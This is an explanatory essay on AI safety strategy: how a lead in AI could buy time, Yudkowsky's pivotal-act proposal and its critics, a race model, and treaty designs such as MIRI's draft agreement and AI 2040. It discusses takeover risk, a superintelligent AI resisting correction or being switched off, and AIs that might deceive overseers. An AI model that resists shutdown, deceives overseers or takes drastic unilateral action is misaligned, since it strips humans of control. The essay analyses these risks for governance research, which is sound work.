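# Using a lead in AI to stop or delay dangerous systems when alignment is not solved

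## What a lead is, and what it can buy besides a solution

In artificial intelligence, a lead is the distance between the most advanced developer or country and the next one. Investors care about it for the revenue, governments for the economic and military advantage, and people who worry about losing control of very capable AI for the time. A developer that is some months ahead can slow down for those months without anyone overtaking it.

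The usual hope is that the leader would use the time to work on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Alignment is hardest in that case because developers' checks on a system's work become less reliable as the work moves beyond what they understand. These checks might fail altogether with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A superintelligent system with aims its developers did not intend could resist correction, and some researchers think human extinction is a possible result.

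Suppose a developer is ahead, dangerous capability is one or two systems away, and nobody can show that the next system will be safe. At least one leading company, Anthropic, has allowed for something like this in writing. On its alignment research blog, it describes a procedure in which staff audit a system by many methods in parallel, rewind part of the training when they find signs of misalignment, and try again until the system appears, "as best we can tell", to be well aligned. If the attempts keep failing in consistent ways, they change plans and try to explain why alignment does not seem tractable. A developer in that position would still have its lead and would have to decide how else to use it.

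### Months, capability and compute

Leads are usually measured in months. The raw lead is how many months ago the leader had the capabilities the follower has now. If the follower's best model in December matches the leader's best model from June, the raw lead is six months. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. People often treat the raw lead as the catch-up time, but the two can differ greatly.

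A lead in capability is how much more the leader's systems can do, and how much capability a lead of a given number of months represents depends on how fast the field is moving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, an organisation that rates models by the length of the tasks they complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Mozilla puts the followers about 4.4 months behind, while the leaders' task length doubles every 5.5 months. The leaders therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. If task length doubled twice as fast, the same 4.4 months would amount to a factor of about three. Human safety researchers would still have 4.4 months to work, but they would have to deal with a larger jump in capability.

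A lead can also be in compute, the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A lead in compute is harder to copy than a lead in method, because chips have to be manufactured. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that lower the compute needed for a given capability, reaches followers through publication, hiring, imitation and theft, a process known as diffusion. But an owner that stops buying chips will still lose its lead, because the amount of new capacity added worldwide is doubling every nine months.

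It also matters whose lead it is, because a country can be well ahead of other countries while none of its companies is well ahead of its rivals. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first at 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, five points above the previous record. Epoch AI found that since January the best freely downloadable models had trailed the frontier by an average of eight points, or four months. By that rough conversion, five points is a lead of two or three months, and a competitor's next release can erase it. So a company that stopped alone would lose its place to an American rival well before a Chinese one. It could use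 the country's longer lead only if its domestic rivals stopped too.

### The size of the leads in late 2026

Most published measurements of a lead compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's interface, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison also roughly measures the gap between the United States and China.

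Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score. On 3 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The strongest American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These are raw leads in the sense above. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it will keep growing by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. Earlier flagship open models were between 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) and 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) behind at release.

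The gap looks wider in cybersecurity, one of the first fields where dangerous capabilities appeared. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on a version of Epoch's index built from security tests. The top open-weight model in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the frontier had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests. The British government's AI Security Institute evaluated slightly older open models itself, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

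Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026 that American labs as a whole were six to nine months ahead of Chinese labs, with roughly seven times the compute. Estimates of the lead range from about three months to about nine.

These figures cover only public releases, so they may understate or overstate the lead. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a leader deciding whether to stop would be looking at its private models. But a follower may also hold back its best system, and a comparison of open with closed models leaves out any Chinese model whose weights are not public.

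The measured lead also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones, probably because developers can train towards questions they have seen, deliberately or not. If so, the shorter estimates understate the lead.

A gap also doesn't show how close either party is to something dangerous. Researchers at Epoch had GLM-5.3 study Firefox security patches that had not yet reached users. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, with no human input, for about $1,000 each. By Barry's measure, that model is half a year behind. If a leader stops today because it fears its next system, its rivals keep the capabilities they already have and stay on course to develop the rest.

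### Burning a lead, dropping out, and stopping together

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives the fullest account of what slowing down could mean in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* One of the essays, *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, distinguishes three abilities a civilisation needs: safety progress, the ability to develop new levels of capability safely; risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be; and capability restraint, the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. The argument for restraint is that safety work takes time and fails if too little time is available before each new stage. Having AI systems do most of the alignment research helps a great deal, but those systems need time too.

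Restraint ranges from pacing, which means developing more capable general AI more slowly than one could, to a halt, in which one actor or all actors stop developing it. Carlsmith's main distinction, however, is about who does the restraining.

An actor burns a lead when it slows down alone while still ahead and uses the time to work on safety. This requires nobody's permission and does little to concentrate power, which Carlsmith regards as a serious danger of international schemes. But the actor can slow down only for as long as its lead lasts. Carlsmith adds that this might not be long if everyone is racing, even if they are racing only to gain a lead they can then burn. On the figures for late 2026, it would be a few months for the United States acting as one, and between zero and about three months for a single American company.

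Dropping out of the race means slowing or stopping even though the developer will fall behind. Carlsmith lists several motives for doing so. The risk of continuing may be too high. A developer may find it unacceptable to be the one that destroys humanity, even if someone else will do it otherwise. It may want to take a little pressure off the others, or to follow the policy it wishes everyone in its position would follow. A company that drops out can keep publishing safety research, and could give that research more of its resources. But any developer that stays in the race still poses the risk that made the company drop out.

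In collective restraint, several actors slow down together, either by agreement or under pressure from an outside authority. Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about domestic regulation. Part of a state's normal job is to solve coordination problems that private firms will not, and states already demand detailed safety cases for nuclear power and commercial flight. No such authority exists over countries, and Carlsmith doubts that creating one would be desirable even if it lowered the risk from misaligned AI. The remaining options range from a treaty that every country joins freely to restraint that one powerful country imposes on the rest.

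Carlsmith thinks that humanity should try hard to make itself able to stop if it must, and that even temporary success would be worth having. But he does not think safety researchers should therefore drop technical work to campaign for restraint.

### How much time, and who has to be willing

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts the possibilities by how much time each yields. He starts from the most political will one could hope for and works down. In this scheme, a handoff is the point at which people turn the remaining safety work over to AI systems.

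| Plan | Who has to be willing | Time for safety work | What the time goes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, under a strong international agreement | About 10 years | Heavy investment in safety during a slow, controlled rise in capability |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | A focused safety effort, inside a lead that the government secures |
| C | The leading company | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then a fast and perhaps "janky" handoff |
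| D | A small team with little support from its company | Almost none | Getting useful research out of the models on limited compute, and preparing a handoff that is plausibly safe |

The last scenario is Plan E, in which hardly anyone is trying and the best remaining move is to build political will. Greenblatt estimates the chance of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, and the gap between them is more informative than either number. On these estimates, the time and willingness available change the risk by tens of percentage points.

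Only Plan C uses up a lead that a company already has. Under Plans A and B, somebody first has to create the time, by agreement or by state power. Given the measurements above, Plan C also looks fairly lucky. It involves a lead of two to nine months. The American lead over China is within that range, but one American company's lead over the next is two months at best. Greenblatt nevertheless concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the staff and leadership of AI companies matter most.

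According to *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, the alignment roadmap that supplements the AI 2040 scenario (confusingly, also called Plan A) sets out what a responsible company should focus on in a Plan C situation. *Ten people on the inside* deals with circumstances much like Plan D, where a handful of safety staff work on a minimal budget in a careless company. Its advice includes planning for research that outsiders can do and the company can import, since most people who worry about such risks will be working elsewhere.

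Plans A to D all put the time into making AI safe, or safe enough to take over the job. A leader who expects that work to fall short could use its margin in five other ways:

- It could force everyone else to stop by means of a pivotal act, a single action, usually done with powerful AI, that makes a large lasting improvement in humanity's prospects, and this stops others without necessarily stopping the leader.
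- It could broker a pause from the front, offering to give up its advantage if rivals halt as well, which stops the leader and others together.
- It could hold rivals back, for instance by keeping chips or methods from them, and slow down inside the longer lead that results, which slows others as well as the leader but need not stop anyone.
- It could release only tool AI, which developers keep limited in autonomy, generality or capability so that people direct its use, and withhold general agents, systems that pursue long tasks by themselves across many fields, a restriction that binds only the leader.
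- It could show others the danger and step back, which stops only the leader unless the evidence persuades the rest.

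## Forcing everyone else to stop: the pivotal act

Whoever leads in AI by a few months could use that time for one decisive act that prevents everyone else from building dangerous AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed this after ruling out gentler options. When he set out the proposal in 2021 and 2022, he thought it was unlikely to work, but that the alternatives were even less likely to.

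### Yudkowsky's argument

The argument begins with how fast a dangerous capability would spread. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with at least the breadth of human ability. He points out that the chips are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing the methods, so actors with less and less of the world's compute become able to build a lethal system. He guesses that two years after the leader can destroy the world, five others will be able to. In a 2021 dialogue with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who is more hopeful about alignment, Yudkowsky said that in the best case, very few actors would have AGI for a period of three months to two years. The leads measured in late 2026 are at the short end of this range or below it.

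His second premise is that persuasion will not stop everyone. Even if all the powerful actors refrain together, smaller ones keep getting closer to the same capability, so restraint only postpones the deadline unless progress in hardware and software stops completely worldwide. In 2022 he could also point to large labs whose leaders openly disdained AI safety. A developer cannot solve the problem by building only harmless systems, either. A sponge is perfectly safe, he writes, but having one does not prevent a rival from destroying the world six months later.

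So the leader has to act while there are still few other developers, and stop them from building an unaligned AGI. It also has to use AI to do this. If people could do it without AI, they could do it today, and Yudkowsky knows of no way they could. The leader should therefore look for the least dangerous and most easily aligned use of a powerful system that would still "flip the gameboard", as he puts it.

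His usual example is to destroy all GPUs, the processors that train and run most AI. He doesn't recommend this, because an AI that carried it out would have to operate in an open and complicated world, which would make it needlessly hard to align. He says he has a better act in mind but does not describe it, because it is also far outside what politicians would consider. He uses the GPU example to show roughly how drastic he thinks the act must be, though it may slightly overstate this. He can also tell anyone outraged by the example that he doesn't plan to do it.

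The second premise is the most open to attack because it is a claim about politics. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who shares many of Yudkowsky's worries, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that getting the world not to build powerful AI would take the kind of international cooperation that has often failed, even when the stakes were plain. But he still thinks an unusual success in ordinary policy is much more likely than Yudkowsky estimates survival to be. To prefer the pivotal act, one would have to be extremely sure that policy will fail, and Christiano doesn't think Yudkowsky knows enough about government to be that sure.

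### A guarded term

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The term is "guarded", meaning that people have a motive to stretch it, so its users ask them not to. For example, a researcher with an AI safety grant might find it easier to write about unemployed truck drivers. He could argue that unemployment slows growth, that slower growth sours relations between countries, and that this makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. Even if every step were true, his paper would be one small influence among thousands, not a pivotal act.

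Until late 2021, "pivotal" described catastrophes as well as good events, so an AI destroying humanity counted as pivotal. Researchers often needed a term for the good events alone, and the word came to mean only events that secure a good outcome for humanity or make one far more likely.

Arbital's list of possible pivotal acts includes raising human intelligence until the best enhanced people clearly surpass everyone else, and using a limited AI to prevent all hostile superintelligences. It does not include curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Both would be fine achievements, but neither would help solve the alignment problem.

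An act can be pivotal without guaranteeing a good outcome. In one of Arbital's examples, a limited AI copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. They might still fail to solve alignment, but they would have more than 800 years to work on it in each calendar month, rather than having to rush to keep up with everyone else.

Delaying AGI does not by itself make an action a pivotal act. In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), Raemon objects to people using the term for anything that holds AGI back by some years or decades. A commenter replied that a six-year delay would be enough if somebody had a second plan that was sure to succeed within that time. Otherwise the delay has to last as long as the alignment work turns out to need, so the length of the delay matters as much as whether the act works.

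### The strawberry task

A pivotal act appeals to a leader who has not solved alignment because the AI has to do only one thing. It does not need to understand what people value or run the world well afterwards. Yudkowsky uses a deliberately trivial example to show how much of the difficulty of alignment remains.

In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a podcast transcript, Yudkowsky imagines asking an AI to make two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level, but not the molecular level. The AI would need to be powerful enough to invent new biotechnology. The task is clearly physically possible and raises no moral question. The hard part is getting the strawberries onto a plate while leaving the rest of the world alone. An AI that maximizes its chance of success has reasons to build more superintelligences to help it, prevent anyone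 from switching it off, and put giant fortresses around the strawberries. Yudkowsky thinks that getting an AI to do the task without any of this is 90 percent of the work of alignment, if not 99.

A pivotal act would be a task of the same kind, with much more at stake. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that he would accept an AGI that completed such an act with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't believe developers are on course to meet even that standard.

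So the pivotal act cannot help a developer that cannot align any powerful AI. It could help one with a partial solution, good enough for a bounded task but not for an AI left to act freely, though Yudkowsky thinks the partial solution is nearly as hard to find as the full one. As of September 2026, one leading company, Anthropic, was not close to either. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes its alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, as saying "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

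In the dialogue, Ngo proposed a different task for the AI, making faster progress on alignment than people can. He expected that systems trained mainly to understand the world and answer questions could become more intelligent than people without being much inclined to pursue goals of their own. Yudkowsky replied that this would be more dangerous than a feat of engineering, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He argued that anyone able to do it safely could perform some easier pivotal act first.

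Yudkowsky allowed for an exception in mathematics. If a machine-readable proof of one theorem, only mildly beyond human reach, would somehow save the world, he thought a system might find it by combining many shallow patterns with a very deep search, and never become dangerous. He said that if such a route existed, it would immediately become the obvious line of research. AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and no catastrophe followed. This is some evidence for Ngo's view, although the models that did it are general-purpose, and the two men were discussing systems that only do mathematics. There is still no known theorem whose proof would stop anybody's AI project.

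### The weak pivotal act

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky denies that there is any "pivotal weak act", meaning a pivotal act that needs only an AI so weak that it would be safe even if misaligned. The AI would also have to be strong enough to prevent every other AGI from destroying the world, and to do something that people could not already do without it. He gives the example of a language model that improves public debate by posting scientifically literate arguments on social media. That might be safe, and even useful, but it would not stop a rival.

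Another option is to confine a powerful AI and have people inspect its plan before anyone carries it out. Yudkowsky argues that the plan would depend on facts about the world that people don't know, so they could neither have made it themselves nor predict everything it would do. He adds that if they could predict all its effects, the AI would be weaker than they are in that field and of little use.

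Christiano disagrees, writing that in almost every area of research and development, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. That is true of a new chip design, but engineers check chips partly by building them and seeing what fails, and nobody can test an act that changes the whole world before carrying it out. Checking also takes time. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a review by lc, a user of the forum LessWrong, guesses that people would need months or years to understand a sufficiently advanced design, even one they could understand in principle. A company with a lead of two or three months would not have that long.

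The same review returns to the question of whether useful abilities can be separated from dangerous ones. Yudkowsky compares this to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, which he says nobody can do. In response, lc argues that AI companies spend billions of dollars training models for particular skills, and that the models then improve at those skills much faster than at anything else. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answers that special training takes a model only slightly beyond the general frontier, and that models trained to be good software engineers also become good lawyers. He adds that the skills easiest to train, such as programming, are among those a cautious developer would least want to improve.

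Only the companies have the measurements needed to determine how far such training carries over. If lc is right, there is more room for an AI that is both useful and safe. But a weak pivotal act also has to stop everyone else, and separable skills don't provide a way to do that. LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts*, an index of posts on the subject, lists new proposals as late as August 2025.

### What the plan does to those who hold it

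Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak act is safe, and concludes from this that no single institution should attempt a strong one. Much of his argument, which he made in two posts in 2022, concerns the years before anyone has an AI capable of the act.

A company that plans to shut down all its competitors by force has to hire people who are willing to do that, or at least to tolerate it. Critch expects such people to distrust neighbouring institutions, which will then refuse to work with them, and to start distrusting one another as the company grows and staff come and go. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he adds that a chief executive would have reason to be nervous of these employees, because someone prepared to break into other companies for the greater good might also take the company's own AI and use it to pursue a different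 idea of the good. If the team did get a powerful system, it would feel pressure to use it quickly, before rivals could defend themselves.

The rivals will find out, since staff move between companies and talk. They then have to fear an attack on their equipment, perhaps a botched one that hurts people, as well as losing the market. Critch expects them to become more desperate, take more risks and try to build advanced AI first. Christiano thinks states would react the same way, with more power to act. A developer strong enough to restrict the world's chips would be strong enough to dictate a new world order, and existing states would be correct to see it as a threat to their existence. Whether or not it had a right to use force, the developer would have to keep governments from stopping it first, and Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard that would be.

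Critch also denies that the first company to build AGI must use it to stop the others. He accepts that AGI could kill everyone, and that one project probably will if the world lets them all continue. He argues that long before a company succeeds, it will have surprising capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help to regulate the rest. He thinks humanity should have some means of disabling hardware in an emergency, but he objects to AI companies being the ones who plan to build and use it.

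Critch's alternative is a "pivotal process", in which many actors each bring about part of a pivotal outcome. One example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can shut down equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. A single company that imposed this system on the world would be committing a pivotal act, but several states and companies could design the parts and install them in their own jurisdictions without giving anyone control of the whole. Critch claims that attempting this is safer and more practical than a pivotal act, because it doesn't change the whole world at once or give anyone reason to fear a sudden seizure of control, but he does not predict that the attempt would succeed.

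Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had chosen the GPU example to be frank about how alarming all such plans are. His reply is a strong objection to the immune system, which would need enormous powers of surveillance however many governments shared them. It doesn't answer Critch's other point, because the hiring problem and the fear among rivals arise when one company holds the plan in private, and both would be smaller if governments debated it in public.

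Others object to looking for single acts at all. In the discussion under Raemon's post, a critic compares AI with a nuclear power station. Heroes can sometimes save a failing reactor, but most of the safety comes from many ordinary precautions that each keep a fault from spreading. A defender of the term answers that general lessons about complex systems are of little use for an unprecedented event, and that vague plans feel hopeful because nobody has had to work out the steps. Raemon takes a middle position, arguing that many plans sound helpful but would not end the period of danger even if people carried out all of them, so it is worth asking how any plan would end it.

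### The effect on the race

*Claim: Credible plans for a “pivotal act” may drive AI race dynamics* formalizes Critch's worry about racing with a small model in which two equally capable developers each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each receives 0. Racing leads to catastrophe with probability p, and a catastrophe is worth −1 to both. If there is no catastrophe, the developer whose AI comes first receives u₁ and the other receives a smaller amount, u₂. The average of u₁ and u₂ is u₊, and half the difference between them is u₋.

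Suppose first that the winner performs a pivotal act and takes control of all further AI development. The world then runs the risk only once, even if both race. If its rival races, a developer can expect (1 − p)u₊ − p from racing too, and (1 − p)u₂ − p from holding back. Since u₊ is larger than u₂, racing is the better reply however high p is. By holding back, the developer would give up an even chance of winning without making the world safer.

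Suppose the winner cannot control the other project. If both race, each carries its own risk p, and the chance of surviving both is (1 − p)². If one holds back, that removes one of the two risks. If its rival is racing, a project gains by racing too only if p is below u₋/(u₊ + 1).

Take u₁ = 1, u₂ = 0.6 and p = 0.6. A developer's expected payoffs are then:

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Winner controls everyone | Winner controls nobody else |
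|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Race | −0.28 | −0.71 |
| Hold back | Race | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Race | Hold back | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Hold back | Hold back | 0 | 0 |

If nobody can take control, a developer does best to hold back whatever its rival does. If the winner takes everything, it is stable for both developers to hold back, but also for both to race because each expects the other to, although both would prefer that neither did. With these numbers, a developer switches to racing once it thinks its rival is more than 71 percent likely to race. (The post wrongly claims that mutual restraint could not survive even a tiny chance of error in this case. A developer who strictly prefers to hold back will tolerate some doubt about the other.) Learning of a plan for a pivotal act could push a rival past such a threshold.

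The model also partly supports Yudkowsky's position. If both developers race anyway, the chance of catastrophe is 60 percent when the winner stops the other and 84 percent when it does not, so the plan makes a race less deadly even though it makes one more likely. And if neither expects a pivotal act, they hold back only if both believe the danger is high. With these payoffs, developers who put p below 11 percent will race whether or not they expect a pivotal act, and Yudkowsky's second premise is that the world will always contain some developers like that.

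### Whether a treaty or a demonstration would count

Arbital's definition of a pivotal act doesn't require AI or force, so a leader might hope to do something pivotal by gentler means. Arbital offers a test in the form of a card game. A dealer works through a deck that contains a few aces, which stand for superintelligences. Red aces are good and black ones are disastrous. A card that permanently keeps all aces from appearing would be pivotal, and so would one that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent. A card that slowed the dealing by 1 percent would not be pivotal, and neither would one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent, though it would be welcome.

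By this test, a treaty that pauses development for a fixed period only delays the danger, unless the work done during the pause greatly changes the odds. A treaty that lasted until alignment was solved would be a much stronger candidate. Arbital treats a similar measure, a unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies, as a borderline case. Even with the longer treaty, the leader who proposed it would not be acting alone. Dozens of governments would have to sign and enforce it, which makes it a pivotal process in Critch's sense. By 2026 MIRI had moved in this direction and was campaigning for an international agreement to stop.

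A public demonstration of danger fails the test more clearly. Its effect depends on how other people respond, and it is one of many things they hear about AI. The term is defined narrowly to exclude such indirect effects. If a demonstration led every government to halt development, the halt might be pivotal, but the demonstration would be one of its causes. Christiano includes convincing demonstrations among the things that would reduce the danger without any one of them needing to be decisive. A leader could attempt either a treaty or a demonstration without first learning to align a powerful system.

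## Brokering a pause from the front

A leader that can't force its rivals to stop might still bargain with them, offering to stop if they do and using its lead of a few months to settle the terms. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give rough estimates of how much time this could gain. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but other countries continued, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The team, which works at MIRI, thinks alignment may take decades, so it wants an agreement that covers everyone.

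### What being ahead adds

The leader in AI can offer to give up its lead in exchange for a pause. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, compared this to nuclear non-proliferation in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), saying that in both cases the leading power restrains itself to get a deal. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) argues that China would benefit from this trade because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement.

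When a follower calls for a pause, others may suspect that it only wants time to catch up. A leader has no need to catch up, but others can still suspect it of trying to make its advantage permanent. To be credible, its offer therefore has to give up some of that advantage. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their proposal.

The leader is also likely to see the danger first. Nobody can confidently predict what a system will be able to do before training it, so for a few months the leader may have the only direct evidence that the next step is dangerous. Rivals would have good reason to doubt this evidence unless they could examine the system themselves.

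The leader's AI systems could help make an agreement enforceable, for example by designing monitoring devices or searching satellite images for undeclared data centres. The other side would want to check any device thoroughly if its rival's AI had designed it.

### A pause between companies

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed an early scheme of this kind for companies. Developers would test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the relevant work and notify the others, who would pause too. They would resume only after studying the capability and meeting agreed safety thresholds.

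Alaga and Schuett considered four ways to hold companies to this: public pressure, an agreement among the developers, a shared auditor, and a legal requirement. They thought the scheme was promising, but warned that competitors might break antitrust law by agreeing to stop work. Companies could also stay out of a voluntary scheme, and a national law would not bind foreign ones. The two most detailed recent designs start with governments instead.

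### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues wrote a full draft treaty, with a commentary on each article. Its central limits are on the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data beforehand, uses only methods on an approved list, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
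| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | Banned |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ threshold. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train another above the threshold. The team would rather limit capability directly, but uses computation as a stand-in because developers can measure it in advance.

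To enforce the limits, governments have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. The threshold follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in realistic use, so they reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore do the permitted training, but a banned run on it would be impractical.

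Inspectors at the declared sites would use cameras and power readings, and would rerun some of the declared jobs to check that the operator had described them honestly. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify. The team thinks intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, is unsure about 1,000, and expects clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. New chips are easier to track because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

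The most controversial part is a ban on research into more capable general AI. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. After four more years at that rate, 16 unmonitored chips could train a model as capable as one at the 10²⁴ limit in nine days, rather than two years. The team estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Governments would check on them through interviews, intelligence gathering and protection for whistleblowers.

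Under the draft, the treaty's technical body could exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, and could allow training above the 10²⁴ limit under supervision. The United States and China would form an executive council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions.

Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, which would also give them a reason to join. If one of them worked towards superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then escalate to disrupting the project in other ways. So although the agreement starts with an offer to rivals, it still relies on force against any that refuse.

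Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't have the will to sign their proposed agreement today. They suggest adopting it in stages, starting with transparency and measures that build confidence between countries, then moving to more burdensome restrictions as concern grows.

### An off switch before a halt

Governments could build much of this machinery without agreeing to halt anything. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, also of MIRI, recommend starting with an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for restricting dangerous AI development worldwide. A government that thinks the danger is remote could support this as insurance while continuing to develop AI. In the draft treaty's terms, the switch would mainly be the ability to locate chips and to check, and if necessary stop, what runs on them.

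The hardware to do this remotely is not ready. Scher and colleagues expect chips that resist tampering by a competent government to take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions could be available within months. Governments would then have to produce the new chips or retrofit old ones, and the team hopes retrofitting would take only one or two more years. Until then, inspectors have to be on site. A leader with a margin of a few months would therefore need others to have started work on the switch well before it saw the danger.

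### AI 2040: Plan A

The second design allows AI to advance, but slowly and in public view. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year story of a successful agreement. In the story, the agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who led the work, told Axios for its *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

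*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the scenario, in which an American president proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers publicly declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI compute. All new training stops in the meantime, though people keep using existing models. Most other countries then join.

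Training restarts in 2030 under four principles. Governments slow development whenever that is necessary to be confident it is safe. Developers publish almost all their research, while customers' use of AI stays private. Companies in many countries can then catch up with the frontier, so the original leader gives up its methods as well as its lead time. The fourth principle is that progress should be reversible, so the governments favour larger data centres, which they can switch off, over better algorithms, which they can't recall after a leak.

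To keep the deal reversible, the plan has China build its new data centres in Canada and the United States build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, the Americans and Canadians would move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy them first. The reverse would happen in Mongolia. Neither country could therefore break the deal and keep the computing power it had built under it.

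In 2035, when AI matches the top human experts in every field, governments pause its development again. Alexander says governments would put these systems to work on alignment in guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries would watch them. Kokotajlo doubts that people could solve alignment in a decade by themselves. He thinks a billion expert-level AIs working at 100 times human speed could plausibly do it in a few years, provided they were not deceiving anyone.

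In 2040 regulators are confident enough to loosen the limits, and a careful advance to superintelligence begins. People hand over so many institutions to AI that they could no longer shut it all down. Kokotajlo says the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

The project recommends all this rather than forecasting it. Hamamoto collects the authors' estimates from a supplement by Eli Lifland, one of the six. The last column gives the range across five authors, and the other columns give Lifland's figures for a plan that governments or companies attempt from early 2029. "Takeoff" is the time between AI that automates coding and AI that could take over.

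| Plan | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| C: the leading company burns some of its lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Rodriguez and Cox report slightly higher odds of adoption, 5 to 20 percent, for Plan A "or something like it". Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures. If they are roughly right, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would reduce the chance of a takeover by about half a point. So it could be worth working for Plan A even though it probably won't happen. But the plan would still be very dangerous, since the authors' individual estimates of the chance of takeover range from 19 to 30 percent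 even if governments adopt it.

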